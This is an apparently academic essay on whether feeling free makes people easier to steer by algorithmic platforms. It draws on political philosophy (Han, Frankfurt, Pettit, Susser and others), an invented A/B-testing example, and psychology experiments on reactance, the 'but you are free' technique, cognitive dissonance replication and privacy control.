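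How much control comes with a given freedom depends partly on choices that designers can revise. Office networks now mostly deliver a message only to the machine it is meant for, and encryption hides the contents of most web traffic. Neither change made it harder to visit a website. Chun's point still holds, because someone can usually see the addresses.

Chun also thinks Deleuze mistook the industry's propaganda for a description of working technology, and so confused what control systems could do with what they probably do. The same warning applies to Han and anyone else who infers a system's power from its makers' advertising.

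### Whether the feeling does any work

Suppose the users of a social network feel watched and hemmed in and come to resent it, but stay because their friends are there. If Han is right, the company should now find them harder to influence, because they have something to resist. His theory therefore predicts a clearly positive interaction. Rouvroy and Berns's theory gives little reason to expect a change, and so predicts no particular interaction, because the ranking still determines what these users see first and they still leave traces. In their example, the traveller buys the ticket because she feels hurried, so the seller may do better by making her feel less free.

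Each account could be right about some systems. A platform that needs people to make videos depends on their enthusiasm, while an airline may need only one purchase from someone who never enjoys the experience.

Feelings do matter to data collection in Rouvroy and Berns's theory. They think people give up data readily because each trace seems trivial and harmless. If people felt spied on at every click, some would search less or switch tracking off, and the profiles would get worse. A feeling of freedom could therefore help an operator collect data without making anyone more responsive to what the operator does with it. An experiment that measured only compliance would not detect this effect.

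The claim that algorithmic power bypasses people's capacity to reflect also needs qualifying. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* adopts much of Rouvroy's account but adds, following Foucault, that people can still question and refuse. In its study, 47 master's students asked platforms such as Spotify and TikTok for the data held on them and kept diaries of what they found. This led them to reflect on the platforms' power over them and on what they would need to have more say. The students were taking a course on the subject and had the researchers' help, so the study shows that such reflection is possible with support but doesn't show that it is common.

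König (2022) argues in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* that user controls, which seem an obvious remedy, also require users to disclose more about themselves. A news filter might have sliders for diversity, negativity and popularity. To set them according to her values, a reader has to decide how much disagreement she wants to meet each morning and express that as a number. König compares this to a psychometric test that users give themselves. Her answers make her "knowable" to the system, whose operator may already be tracking her in other ways.

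König's best evidence comes from a study in which people helped design software for sharing out donated food. They had to say, for instance, how heavily to weigh a district's poverty against the travel time to reach it. Some noticed that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and found that giving scores helped them reconcile their beliefs. They may have come to understand their values better, but they also learned to state them in a form the software could use.

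This differs from Han's picture, because a reader who sets the sliders may gain real control over what she sees. The downside for her also depends on who receives the settings, and if they never leave her phone, the company learns nothing from them. Letting software infer her values from her behaviour could easily be worse. König points out that if someone regularly gives in to desires she would rather not indulge, a system that learns from her behaviour may get better at evoking those desires. A slider lets her ask for something other than what she usually clicks on.

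### Criticism of Han, and some replies

Sánchez Lorda credits *Infocracy* with explaining a complicated subject clearly, but finds that it treats people mainly as passive victims of algorithms and supports its claims with theory instead of empirical evidence. The New Atlantis partly defends Han by describing his books as thinking "in movements rather than arguments". On this reading, Han is describing a mood, and readers can judge the description by whether they recognise it. That may be a good way to judge an account of what modern exhaustion is like. But the claim that a feeling secures a regime is causal, and readers can't confirm it by recognising their own exhaustion.

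According to The New Atlantis, Han also regards burnout, depression and anxiety as signs that the new order is succeeding. If contentment would show the same thing, neither observation supports his theory. Han could make the theory more testable by relying on his claim that people who fail under this system blame themselves. If he is right, people who burn out chasing targets they set themselves should blame their employers less, and protest less, than people who burn out under a manager's orders.

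Both reviewers object that Han neglects resistance. Haman lists protest movements that used phones and social media, among them Occupy Wall Street and the Romanian anti-corruption protests of 2017. Han does not deny that people protest. In *Why revolution is no longer possible*, published by openDemocracy, he asks why such resistance "so quickly" comes to nothing. But resistance sometimes gets results, as when the Romanian government took only days to withdraw the decree that had set off the 2017 protests. A defender could correctly say that the protesters were opposing a government and not the platforms they organised on. But *Infocracy* calls digital communities "incapable of acting politically", and a defender who argues this way gives up that claim for the more modest one that people rarely rebel against a service they enjoy.

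The Living Library's extract from *Psychopolitics* comes with the objection that violence has not gone away, and that Western states have merely outsourced their torture chambers. Han's distinction between the force used to set up a system and the power that keeps it going is a reasonable reply. His example is Margaret Thatcher, who fought the trade unions to impose a new economic order that, he argues, seduction has preserved since. The reply works less well for the influencers he discusses. Sánchez Lorda notes that to pay their bills, they must keep producing content that people see. An influencer may know exactly what the ranking rewards and dislike it, but still post every day because they need the income.

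Han's observations do not always fit his theory either. He writes that people today do not feel they are under surveillance. Yet in a 2021 interview, he took the return of Orwell's *1984* to the bestseller lists as a sign that people "sense that something is wrong". The two statements are compatible, since someone can feel uneasy about the internet in general and still feel free while scrolling. But if the unease is widespread and people keep scrolling anyway, ignorance cannot explain why they do.

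### How product tests could select for designs that feel free

The main gap in Han's theory is that it doesn't explain why permissive designs should spread. Product testing may explain this, and it can also provide the feedback missing from older theories of ideology.

Suppose a food delivery company wants customers to add a dessert to their orders, and it randomly shows each customer one of two designs (an A/B test). Design A covers the screen with an offer that comes back twice after the customer refuses. Design B makes one suggestion, with a "no thanks" button as large as the button for accepting. In this invented example, of every 100 customers who see A, 12 buy a dessert they would not otherwise have bought, and 5 delete the app in annoyance. With B, 9 buy an extra dessert and 1 deletes the app. If the company subtracts the customers it loses from those it steers into buying dessert,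 A scores 7 and B scores 8, so it keeps B.

Nobody at the company needs to think about freedom or know why B loses fewer people. If customers leave mainly because they feel pushed, a long series of such tests will fill the app with polite suggestions that are easy to refuse. Such a series can be long; Yeung reports that in the mid-2010s Facebook typically changed its news feed algorithm two or three times a week.

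This selection supports the dependence claim less than it may seem to. B steers fewer people than A and is chosen only because more of them stay. If the same percentages applied every month to the customers who remain, after a year A would have sold about 110 extra desserts for every 100 original customers and B about 102, but B's total would pass A's in the seventeenth month. So a design that leaves people feeling free might steer them more often in the long run even if it works less well each time. The test also measures departures rather than feelings. Customers might prefer B only because it takes less time to dismiss, and the company would have to ask them to find out.

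The selection can also run the other way. If w is the number of steered customers that the company would give up to keep one customer, B wins only when

9 − w > 12 − 5w, or equivalently w > 0.75.

A business that expects to sell to each person once, such as a website for tourists, has little reason to care whether customers return. At w = 0.5, A scores 9.5 and B scores 8.5. A short test can also favour A if it ends before annoyed customers leave.

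Leaving may also be hard, perhaps because the app is the only one that delivers in town. Suppose only one in five of the customers who would have left can now leave, and w is 1 again.

| | Steered | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, leaving is easy | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Design B, leaving is easy | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Design A, leaving is hard | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Design B, leaving is hard | 9 | 0.2 | 8.8 |

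The company now keeps A, and its customers put up with the nagging. We would therefore expect Han's friendly power in services that people can easily leave and whose owners want them to return. Where people have nowhere else to go, testing gives the owner no reason to be gentle, and may even reward making it harder to leave. If the company moves the "delete account" button three menus down, fewer customers will leave and the score will rise, even though they feel no freer.

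## When steering takes away the freedom of someone who feels free

Suppose the company behind the video app the woman uses has kept adjusting its ranking for a year, and she now watches for two hours a day instead of one. A randomised comparison has shown that the new ranking makes people watch longer, and we can assume it caused her extra hour. She has the same options as before. She feels free while she watches, and at the end of the year she says she is content with how she spent her evenings.

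She is being steered and feels free, so the coexistence claim holds for her. Philosophers disagree about whether she has lost any freedom, mostly because they look at different facts about her. Her feeling free doesn't settle the question on any of the main accounts, though it comes close on one.

### Nobody stopped her

The simplest account says people are free to the extent that others don't obstruct them. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in a 1958 lecture, and *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes his scheme as still the predominant way of sorting ideas of freedom. The viewer is free in this sense, because the ranking moves some videos up and others down but she can reach all of them. The company would take away her freedom if, for example, it blocked her searches, but anything short of obstruction counts as ordinary influence. An outsider can check this without knowing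 what she thinks or feels. The drawback is that the verdict would be the same if she hated the habit and had tried five times to quit.

Berlin contrasted negative liberty with positive liberty, or being one's own master, which a person can lose to her own cravings. He distrusted the idea of positive liberty because rulers could claim to know what people's real selves wanted, much as a critic might claim to know their true needs in Marcuse's sense. Later philosophers tried to define self-mastery so that each person judges for herself what she really wants.

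### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A viewer's wish to watch another video is a first-order desire. If she also wants that wish to move her, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He illustrates this with drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him, so when he gives in, he acts against his will. Another, the "wanton", never considers which of his desires he wants to be moved by. Lecture notes from Pomona College summarise Frankfurt's third case, an addict who is delighted with his addiction. Frankfurt says that this willing addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will".

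The viewer looks most like the willing addict, but being content doesn't quite put her in his position. She must also have asked herself whether she wants to be moved by the pull of the next video, and approve of it. If so, she watches freely. If she has never asked, she is a wanton about her viewing, and Frankfurt doesn't count a wanton's will as free.

Even then, her will may not be free. Frankfurt says that the willing addict acts freely but does not have a free will, because he would crave the drug and take it even if he came to hate it. Perhaps the app would likewise keep the viewer watching for the second hour even if she wanted to stop, but she has no occasion to find out as long as she never wants to.

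A desire can also pass Frankfurt's test for acting freely when somebody else has engineered it entirely. Suppose people who feel guilty about watching tend to close the app. A system that keeps whatever lengthens viewing could learn to show them videos about the value of rest and the foolishness of always being productive, without anyone at the company planning it. After six months the viewer wants to watch more and, having thought about it, approves of wanting to. The ranking has produced both the desire and the approval. She still passes, because the test depends on how her desires fit together now. Frankfurt says in a footnote that there is no essential restriction on the basis on which people form second-order volitions. Adding a third layer of desires wouldn't help, since the feed could shape that too.

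Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He later wrote that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person could still be responsible for acting on it, because circumstances beyond our control have shaped us all.

### How she came to want it

John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, thinks the origin of a desire does matter. He observes that hypnosis changes what people prefer to do without stopping them from doing anything, so a theory based only on obstacles won't account for it. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains that Christman adds a historical component to theories like Frankfurt's.

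Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

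We can apply this by imagining that someone shows the viewer a record of her year, with the tests the company ran, the clips that kept her up and the time of night when she was easiest to keep watching. The question is whether she would have resisted if she had seen all this as it happened. Her contentment suggests that she wouldn't have, but doesn't prove it, because people can like a result and object to the process. A man may be glad that he can swim and still resent his father for teaching him by throwing him off a pier. Two equally contented viewers who spend the same extra hour on the same app can therefore get opposite verdicts, because one would have accepted the steering and the other would have switched the app off.

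The second condition deals with at least some engineered approval. If the next video starts before she has time to think, her failure to resist doesn't count in the company's favour. But applying the condition requires deciding what inhibits reflection. The videos in praise of rest may have dulled her judgment, or they may have given her a decent argument that was new to her. The test is also hypothetical, and what she would have done might depend on accidents such as her mood that day. Like the similar test that Geuss and Williams proposed for ideology, it requires critics to accept her answer.

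### Who can change the ranking

Philip Pettit's account of freedom can be applied without inspecting her desires. On his definition, which Hamilton quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in certain of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political theory, which opposes arbitrary power, and its standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave may do as he likes all day and be fond of his master, but he is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he chose. The definition doesn't refer to anyone's feelings, so a questionnaire showing that the slave felt thoroughly autonomous would be irrelevant.

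Oddly, this means that if the company can rearrange what the viewer sees whenever it likes, and nobody can hold it to account, it already dominated her when she watched for only one hour. The extra hour is not what makes her unfree, and the company would still dominate her if it steered her towards going to bed early.

Hamilton argues that companies have this kind of power through social media and targeted advertising. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window so that adverts on his other devices won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour in anticipation, like a slave humouring his master.

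It is less clear that a ranking interferes with anyone. Pettit limits interference to more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's choice situation, and a company that makes its feed more entertaining may not be doing that. But he also says that freedom requires open doors and no doorkeeper who can "close a door—or jam it, or conceal it". Pushing a video far down a feed looks much like concealing a door.

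One objection is that she can delete the app. Hamilton replies that avoiding targeted adverts would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet, and that people who quit social media are still governed by politicians whom other users elect. The first reply has some force against a company like Google, which also handles people's email and documents, but much less against one video app among several. The second concerns platforms' power over a whole political community, and doesn't show that this company has power over her evenings. If she could easily move to a rival, the company would have little power over her.

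Hamilton also maintains that power can make people unfree even if it is never used, so it hardly matters whether recommendations actually radicalise people, which some recent research has questioned. That follows from the definition, but the company must still be able to steer people. Hamilton cites an experiment in which Facebook varied the mix of positive and negative posts in people's feeds and found that their own posts shifted to match. The shift was at most about one word in a thousand, which is evidence that Facebook had some capacity to steer people, but not much.

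Some defenders of non-interference, notably Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think they can explain the slave's case without Pettit's theory. They argue that the master may well interfere one day, and that this probability already reduces the slave's freedom. By this reasoning, the viewer loses freedom only in proportion to the chance that the company will obstruct her.

### What she doesn't know

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is hidden. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work later. She can persuade them by pointing out that shoppers stay out late in summer or by offering overtime pay, or she can coerce them by threatening their jobs. Either way, the staff understand what she is doing and make the decision themselves, even if the threat leaves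 them only one acceptable option. Manipulation, by contrast, influences a person's decision without the person noticing.

Susser and colleagues test the idea with two stories about a man who loves martinis. In the first, he should not drink, and his friends parade fine martinis in front of him until he gives in. In the second, other friends hear that he is planning an evening of drinking, which he agrees is a bad idea. They post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he is likely to see them, and he stays sober. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated him, because he knew what the first group was doing. In their view, manipulation depends on whether the person is aware of the influence, not on whether his choice is rational or good for him.

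So the viewer's contentment doesn't clear the company, and neither would proof that the extra hour did her good. She presumably knows that software picks the videos and that the company wants her to keep watching, but she doesn't know the software has learnt that after ten at night she will sit through almost any number of quarrels between neighbours. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in people's decision-making. That description would cover the late-night quarrels, but not a feed that had merely got better at finding films she likes.

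Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Algorithms*, object that this account seems to make any influence on people's reflection manipulative. The objection is too strong, since the friends with the martinis influence him openly and Susser and colleagues don't count that as manipulation. A more serious disagreement is over whether manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, holds that it is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning roughly that the manipulator doesn't care whether the influence gives people good reasons. If the company explained its methods in a banner and went on maximising minutes, it would stop manipulating her on Susser and colleagues' view but not on Klenk's.

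Susser and colleagues also write that once people become aware of an influence, they can weigh it and try to resist it. That doesn't establish the concealment claim, because the viewer could know all about the neighbours and still watch.

### Her plans, and where the hours lead

Graff doubts that anyone at such a company need intend to manipulate, and proposes looking at risks to autonomy instead. In Graff's story, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her feed shows her photos of friends at parties, and she begins to feel dissatisfied with her life. Then an advert for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. A single concert makes little difference, but if this keeps happening, much of her life will no longer follow from anything she decided.

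Graff concludes from this that people are autonomous only if they can act for good reasons and the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments. A feed can undermine that fit by creating a passing mood, or by detecting and exploiting one, even if every reason it offers is good.

It therefore matters what the extra hour replaced. If the viewer had meant to practise the cello, she has become less autonomous, however good the videos were. If she had no plans for the evening, she may have lost nothing. Her contentment doesn't show which is true, because she may be content as a result of giving up on the cello. Graff notes that people who keep failing to follow a plan may begin to question the plan itself. Coherence alone would also be a poor test, since, as Christman points out, an entire life can be "coherently" manipulated. Graff's first condition is partly meant to exclude such cases.

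On this view, the company can wrong her even if she keeps her autonomy, because it exposes her to a predictable and avoidable risk. Graff compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whether or not a particular person develops cancer. But decades of medical evidence show the danger of asbestos, whereas Graff offers examples mainly as illustrations, leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work, and describes findings on social media and self-esteem as somewhat inconclusive.

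*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about larger choices. Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt for a new life when they face the decision as their own, convert when something overrides their agency, and drift when they commit themselves through small steps without noticing. Someone may be satisfied with a life she drifted into or suffer in one she opted for. The illusion of opting arises when AI systems weaken people's ability to make a meaningful choice while leaving them with the appearance of one. This can happen even when people have options and don't feel coerced.

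One extra hour is a much smaller decision, but after five years the viewer will have spent about 1,800 extra hours on the app, and she may have stopped being someone who plays the cello without ever deciding to stop. If so, she drifted into that change rather than choosing it, even though she is content.

People also drifted into careers and marriages long before feeds existed. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but argues that AI is different because it can make a path look settled before anyone has tested it. That is plausible for a chatbot advising a student on what to study. It fits a video feed less well, since the feed doesn't recommend any future to her. Ji's remedies, such as keeping alternatives visible and helping people return to paths they abandoned, would still help her somewhat.

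### The case for the company

The company can begin by saying that every desire has causes. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) presents a version of this, known as the manipulation argument, using a student called Beth. Manipulators have altered her character so that she chooses to study and skips a camping trip. She doesn't seem responsible for the choice. The argument is that if determinism is true, there is no relevant difference between Beth and anyone whose character came from genes and upbringing, so nobody is ever responsible. The company can reverse the argument by starting from the claim that ordinary people are responsible for their choices. If nothing relevant separates them from the viewer, then she is responsible too.

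Critics have to find a difference. One candidate is that the manipulators changed Beth without her consent, but parents routinely do that to their children. Another is that she was subject to somebody else's will. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, groups the views that rely on this and discusses their difficulties. A familiar difficulty is that a blind force could have had the same effect. If a software bug had produced exactly the same feed, the viewer would have the same desires and spend her evenings the same way, and it is hard to see why her choices would be any freer.

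P. F. Strawson suggests a better reply in *Freedom and Resentment*. Psychoanalysts talk of restoring a patient's freedom when his behaviour comes to reflect conscious purposes instead of unconscious ones. His behaviour may have had causes all along, so his freedom depends on the kind of cause. This answers the general argument, though the company can still say that its feed is a harmless kind of cause.

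Its next point is that videos have to appear in some order. We measured the extra hour against the old ranking, which engineers had also designed, and a purely chronological feed would favour whoever posts most often. If the old ranking was bad at finding what she liked, the new one may have removed an obstacle, and might even have helped her find a cello teacher. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues more broadly that people have always lived within structures that shape their choices, such as laws, schools and prices, and that tools can free their attention for more important decisions. The essay's defence weakens as software moves from extending people's judgment to imitating or replacing it, because people learn to deliberate well through practice.

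Finally, letting someone else choose can itself be an autonomous act, as when a diner orders the chef's menu. Christman remarks that for any process that seems to subvert autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. Newspaper readers do something similar. Rydenfelt and colleagues interviewed 11 people from the Finnish media, mostly editors in chief, about personalised news. Many said that readers make their real choice when they pick a publication, and then expect journalists to select the stories. They applied the same reasoning to news organisations' own algorithms, but were warier of social media. Editors have an interest in saying so, and the study included no readers.

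The study distinguishes three concepts of autonomy: freedom of choice, authenticity (having desires of one's own) and responsiveness to reasons. The interviewees thought personalisation could both help and harm readers, sometimes under the same concept of autonomy. For example, it might serve people's own interests better or manipulate those interests.

But delegation covers only what a person has delegated. A diner who asks the waiter to choose is asking for a good dinner, not for the fish the kitchen needs to get rid of. The viewer lets the app choose her videos, but that doesn't mean she has let it choose her bedtime. The company's defence is therefore stronger for what she watched than for how long she watched.

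### Changing one detail at a time

Small changes to the case separate the accounts.

| What freedom requires | She learns how the ranking works and carries on | A body answerable to users can overrule the ranking | She comes to hate the habit but cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstruction | Free | Free | Free |
| Endorsing the desire that moves her | Free, if she approves of it | Free, if she approves of it | Unfree |
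| Accepting how the desire formed | Free, if she can reflect clearly | Depends on whether she would have resisted | Probably unfree |
| No unchecked power over her | Unfree, unless she can easily leave | Free | Unfree, unless someone can check the company |
| No hidden influence | Free | Unfree, if the influence stays hidden | Unfree, if the influence stays hidden |

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the accounts suit different purposes. A regulator may prefer Pettit's, which doesn't require prying into users' minds, while a friend worried about her might find Frankfurt's more useful. A company could also satisfy all five by explaining its ranking, letting her set a binding limit and accepting outside oversight, provided she approved of the result.

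Frankfurt and Pettit disagree more fundamentally, about whether endorsing one's life is enough for freedom. If it is, the viewer can be free under a company that answers to nobody. But it is not enough if the kindly master's slave is unfree even when he has thought hard about his life and endorses it. More facts about the viewer would not settle the disagreement, since both sides could agree on all of them.

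## Experiments that raise the feeling of freedom or control

Whether feeling free makes people easier to steer is an empirical question. Psychologists have run experiments close to this question since the 1960s, mostly without algorithms in mind. The researchers say or show something that should make some people feel freer than others, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare the groups.

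### Reactance

Reactance is the usual reason to expect a difference. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Jack Brehm, who described it in 1966 as a motivation to restore a threatened freedom. For example, a man who has been thinking of cutting down on alcohol may resent a leaflet that says he must stop drinking, think of reasons why it is wrong, and have a beer anyway. A leaflet that gave the same facts but left the decision to him would threaten his freedom less.

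Pushy wording provokes people. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which pools 33 studies, puts the correlation between freedom-threatening language and reactance at 0.20, or a difference in reactance of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between people who read threatening messages and people who read non-threatening ones. It is less clear whether provoked people are also harder to persuade. Earlier findings were inconsistent, so Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled research on health messages covering 10,658 people in *Words that trigger*. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, a news account of a meta-analysis of such messages, reports that people who felt strong reactance were less likely to agree with what they read.

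The researchers in these studies threatened people's freedom, whereas Han's version of the dependence claim is about what happens when people feel free. In reactance theory, resistance begins with a threat to freedom, so increasing the sense of freedom in someone who already feels free should not make her more compliant. If reactance is the whole mechanism, an operator should avoid seeming to push, but gains nothing by making people feel freer than that.

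Reactance may not keep rising as a restriction becomes more severe. Schumpe and Leander describe a later theory of Brehm's in which reactance is weak both when a restriction is trivial and when the forbidden thing has become impossible. People seem to resist a ban more just before it takes effect than afterward. A service whose users have given up on leaving might therefore meet as little resistance as one whose users feel free. This is all somewhat speculative, because researchers mostly measure reactance as anger plus counterarguments, and Schumpe and Leander say that the motivation behind it remains largely an assumption.

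### "But you are free to refuse"

One simple way to raise people's sense of freedom is to mention it. In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* (Guéguen and Pascual, 2000), four young people asked 80 strangers in a mall for coins for the bus. With half of the strangers, they added, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Nineteen of those 40 people agreed, compared with four of the 40 who heard only the request. Among those who agreed, the people told they were free gave an average of 7.05 francs and the others gave 3.25, when a bus ticket cost 6.80.

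The design suits the dependence claim well in two respects. The sentence leaves people's options as they were, since anyone can refuse a stranger. And hardly anyone hands bus fare to a person who hasn't asked for it, so the two unsteered groups, Y(0,1) and Y(0,0), would both score close to zero. The interaction is then simply the gap between the two groups who heard a request, or 37.5 percentage points. (An open request is a much plainer influence than a tuned ranking, but it does get people to do what someone else wants.)

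That reading assumes the sentence made people feel freer, but Guéguen and Pascual did not ask them whether it did. They suggest four explanations. The sentence may have made people feel free and so more committed to helping, or led them to see the decision as their own. But it may also have reminded them of a duty to help, or made them feel guilty about refusing. If people gave money out of guilt, the result is hardly an example of control through a feeling of freedom. The extra sentence also made the request longer and more polite, and another polite remark might have worked as well. The requesters knew which version they were delivering and may have delivered the one with the extra sentence more warmly. With only 40 people in each group, the estimate is also imprecise, and the 95% interval around the 37.5-point gap runs from about 19 to 56 points.

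*The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), which Pascual co-wrote, combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants in total. The average effect was g = 0.44, where g is the difference between groups in standard deviations. If 20% of people would normally grant a request, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 36%.

The average is probably too high. Fillon and colleagues judged only seven of the studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect shrank to g = 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.40. With an effect of that size, about 23% of people in the same example would agree, though the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 34%. These seven studies therefore don't establish whether the sentence makes people more likely to agree, makes them less likely to, or has no effect.

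The team also estimated that only 6% of experiments like these would produce a statistically significant result if nobody held back the failures. If the sentence had no effect, about 5% would still be significant by chance. So the literature may consist largely of chance results, with the failures left unpublished. The effect was also stronger face to face than in other settings, which fits the explanations based on guilt and manners and gives less reason to expect the effect in software.

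### Arguing for the other side

Feeling free might also affect what people believe after they comply. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people find inconsistency between their thoughts or actions unpleasant and try to get rid of it. A student who opposes higher tuition fees but has just written a page in favour of them can blame the order if a professor told her to write it. But if she thinks she chose to write it, the easiest way to remove the inconsistency may be to decide that higher fees aren't so bad.

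Psychologists call this procedure induced compliance. It resembles Pascal's idea, which Althusser adopted, that people who kneel and pray will come to believe. Under the theory behind the procedure, they should believe more firmly if they feel they chose to kneel. If the theory is right, a ruler or a platform that leaves people feeling free gets their agreement as well as their obedience.

For decades the experiments seemed to confirm it. One from 1983, with 30 participants, reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries.

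In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in fees and wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter told some students to begin writing. Others were reminded that taking part was voluntary and "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing, and given a form to sign. A third group got the same reminder but wrote about other policies the university might look into. The main analysis covered 3,822 people after exclusions, mostly of students who had guessed the purpose or were about to leave the university.

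| Average on a nine-point scale | Wrote for higher fees, reminded they could refuse | Wrote for higher fees, told to begin | Wrote on other policies, reminded they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the fee rise afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

The reminder that students could refuse raised felt freedom by about two points, as intended, but made no difference to attitudes. Arguing for higher fees moved students about half a point towards supporting them, compared with writing about something else, and the shift was the same whether or not they had heard that they could refuse. The design doesn't give the full interaction because it lacks a group that had to write about other policies without hearing that they could refuse. But being ordered to write about library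 hours, for example, probably wouldn't change anyone's mind about fees. If so, the interaction is 0.03 points, and the top of its 95% interval is only about 0.2 points.

The students' discomfort followed the same pattern. Those who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, and equally conflicted whether they had chosen to or been told to. Among those given a choice, the more conflicted students supported the rise less afterwards, although the theory predicts that conflict increases support. Perhaps the students persuaded themselves a little just by thinking of arguments, which doesn't require feeling free.

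The trial also recorded whether students complied. Among those reminded that they could refuse, 11% either refused to write or did not stick to the side they had to argue, compared with 6% of those told to begin. With roughly 1,400 students in each group, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. In this trial, then, the group that felt freer did slightly less of what the experimenter wanted, the opposite of what the dependence claim predicts. But the reminder may have reduced compliance partly because it told students they would get their course credit either way, so refusing was safe.

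### The dispute over the replication

Defenders of the theory objected that the students who simply had to begin still felt too free. These students' average of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale. If dissonance begins once people feel moderately free, both groups may have passed that point, and the experiment would have compared two groups with the same amount of dissonance.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, who had all worked on the replication, accept in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that the figure was higher than in most earlier studies. But they found nine earlier studies in which the "low choice" group had felt even freer, and researchers had taken those results as support for the theory. They also point out that psychologists have never agreed on whether there is a threshold. If there is one, the theory has the same ceiling as reactance, and making people feel freer would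 achieve nothing once they feel moderately free, as most app users presumably do.

The earlier studies were also weak evidence. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred of them, most with 10 to 25 people in each group, and none was preregistered. With 15 people in a group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. Smaller effects show up in such studies mainly when chance exaggerates them.

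In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the replication data, grouping students by how free they reported feeling rather than by what the experimenter had said. Among those who had argued for the unwelcome policy, only students who reported a high degree of choice had changed their attitudes to match their arguments. They conclude that the feeling of choice matters after all, and that the reminder was a poor way to produce it.

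The trouble is that students who felt free may have differed from the others to begin with. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 students care strongly about fees and 100 don't much mind. Those who care resent the task, so only 20 of them report feeling free, and none of them changes their view. Of those who don't mind, 80 report feeling free, and all 100 shift by two points. The average shift among students who felt free is then

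(20 × 0 + 80 × 2) / 100 = 1.6 points,

and among those who did not it is

(80 × 0 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 0.4 points.

In this example, strong views reduced both the feeling of freedom and the shift in attitude, so the gap of 1.2 points arose without the feeling having any effect. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that people who generally feel in charge of their lives may also be more relaxed about changing their minds. The shift in attitude could also have caused the feeling, because the students rated their freedom after they had given their attitudes. A student who had come round to the fee rise might remember writing the essay willingly.

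Random assignment avoids these problems, because students who care about fees are about equally common in both groups and the reminder comes before any change of mind. The reanalysis is a good reason to repeat the experiment with a group that feels really constrained, but not to set aside the randomised result.

### Control over personal information

The evidence for the dependence claim is better in studies of how much people choose to reveal about themselves. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) suspected that people who feel in control of their information become careless with it, just as drivers who wear seat belts may drive more recklessly.

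In the first study, the researchers invited 132 students to fill in profiles for a new campus networking site. The survey had 40 questions, some of them intrusive, and students could skip any of them. Half of the students were told that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The second group revealed less, even though their answers were less likely to be published. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the group that was certain of publication.

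Brandimarte and colleagues interpret the lottery as a loss of control, which is only partly right. Students in both groups could keep anything private by leaving a question blank. The lottery stopped them from ensuring that an answer would be published, but it also made the outcome uncertain. A student may see little point in writing a frank profile that nobody might read, or may distrust a site that publishes people by lottery. Brandimarte and colleagues address the first possibility by showing that students in the lottery wrote just as much in reply to open-ended questions about their courses. With only 132 people, that is weak evidence that there was no difference, and it doesn't address distrust. A version in which each student set her own odds of publication would keep the uncertainty and restore much of the control.

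The second study, with 200 students, repeated the comparison and asked students how they felt. Students in the lottery reported feeling much less control, by about two standard deviations. They also reported far more concern about privacy, so the lottery changed at least two feelings. Some students also learned that teaching staff would be able to read the site. This made students in the lottery answer fewer intrusive questions, but it made less difference when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues infer that feeling in control of publication distracts people from asking who will read the result.

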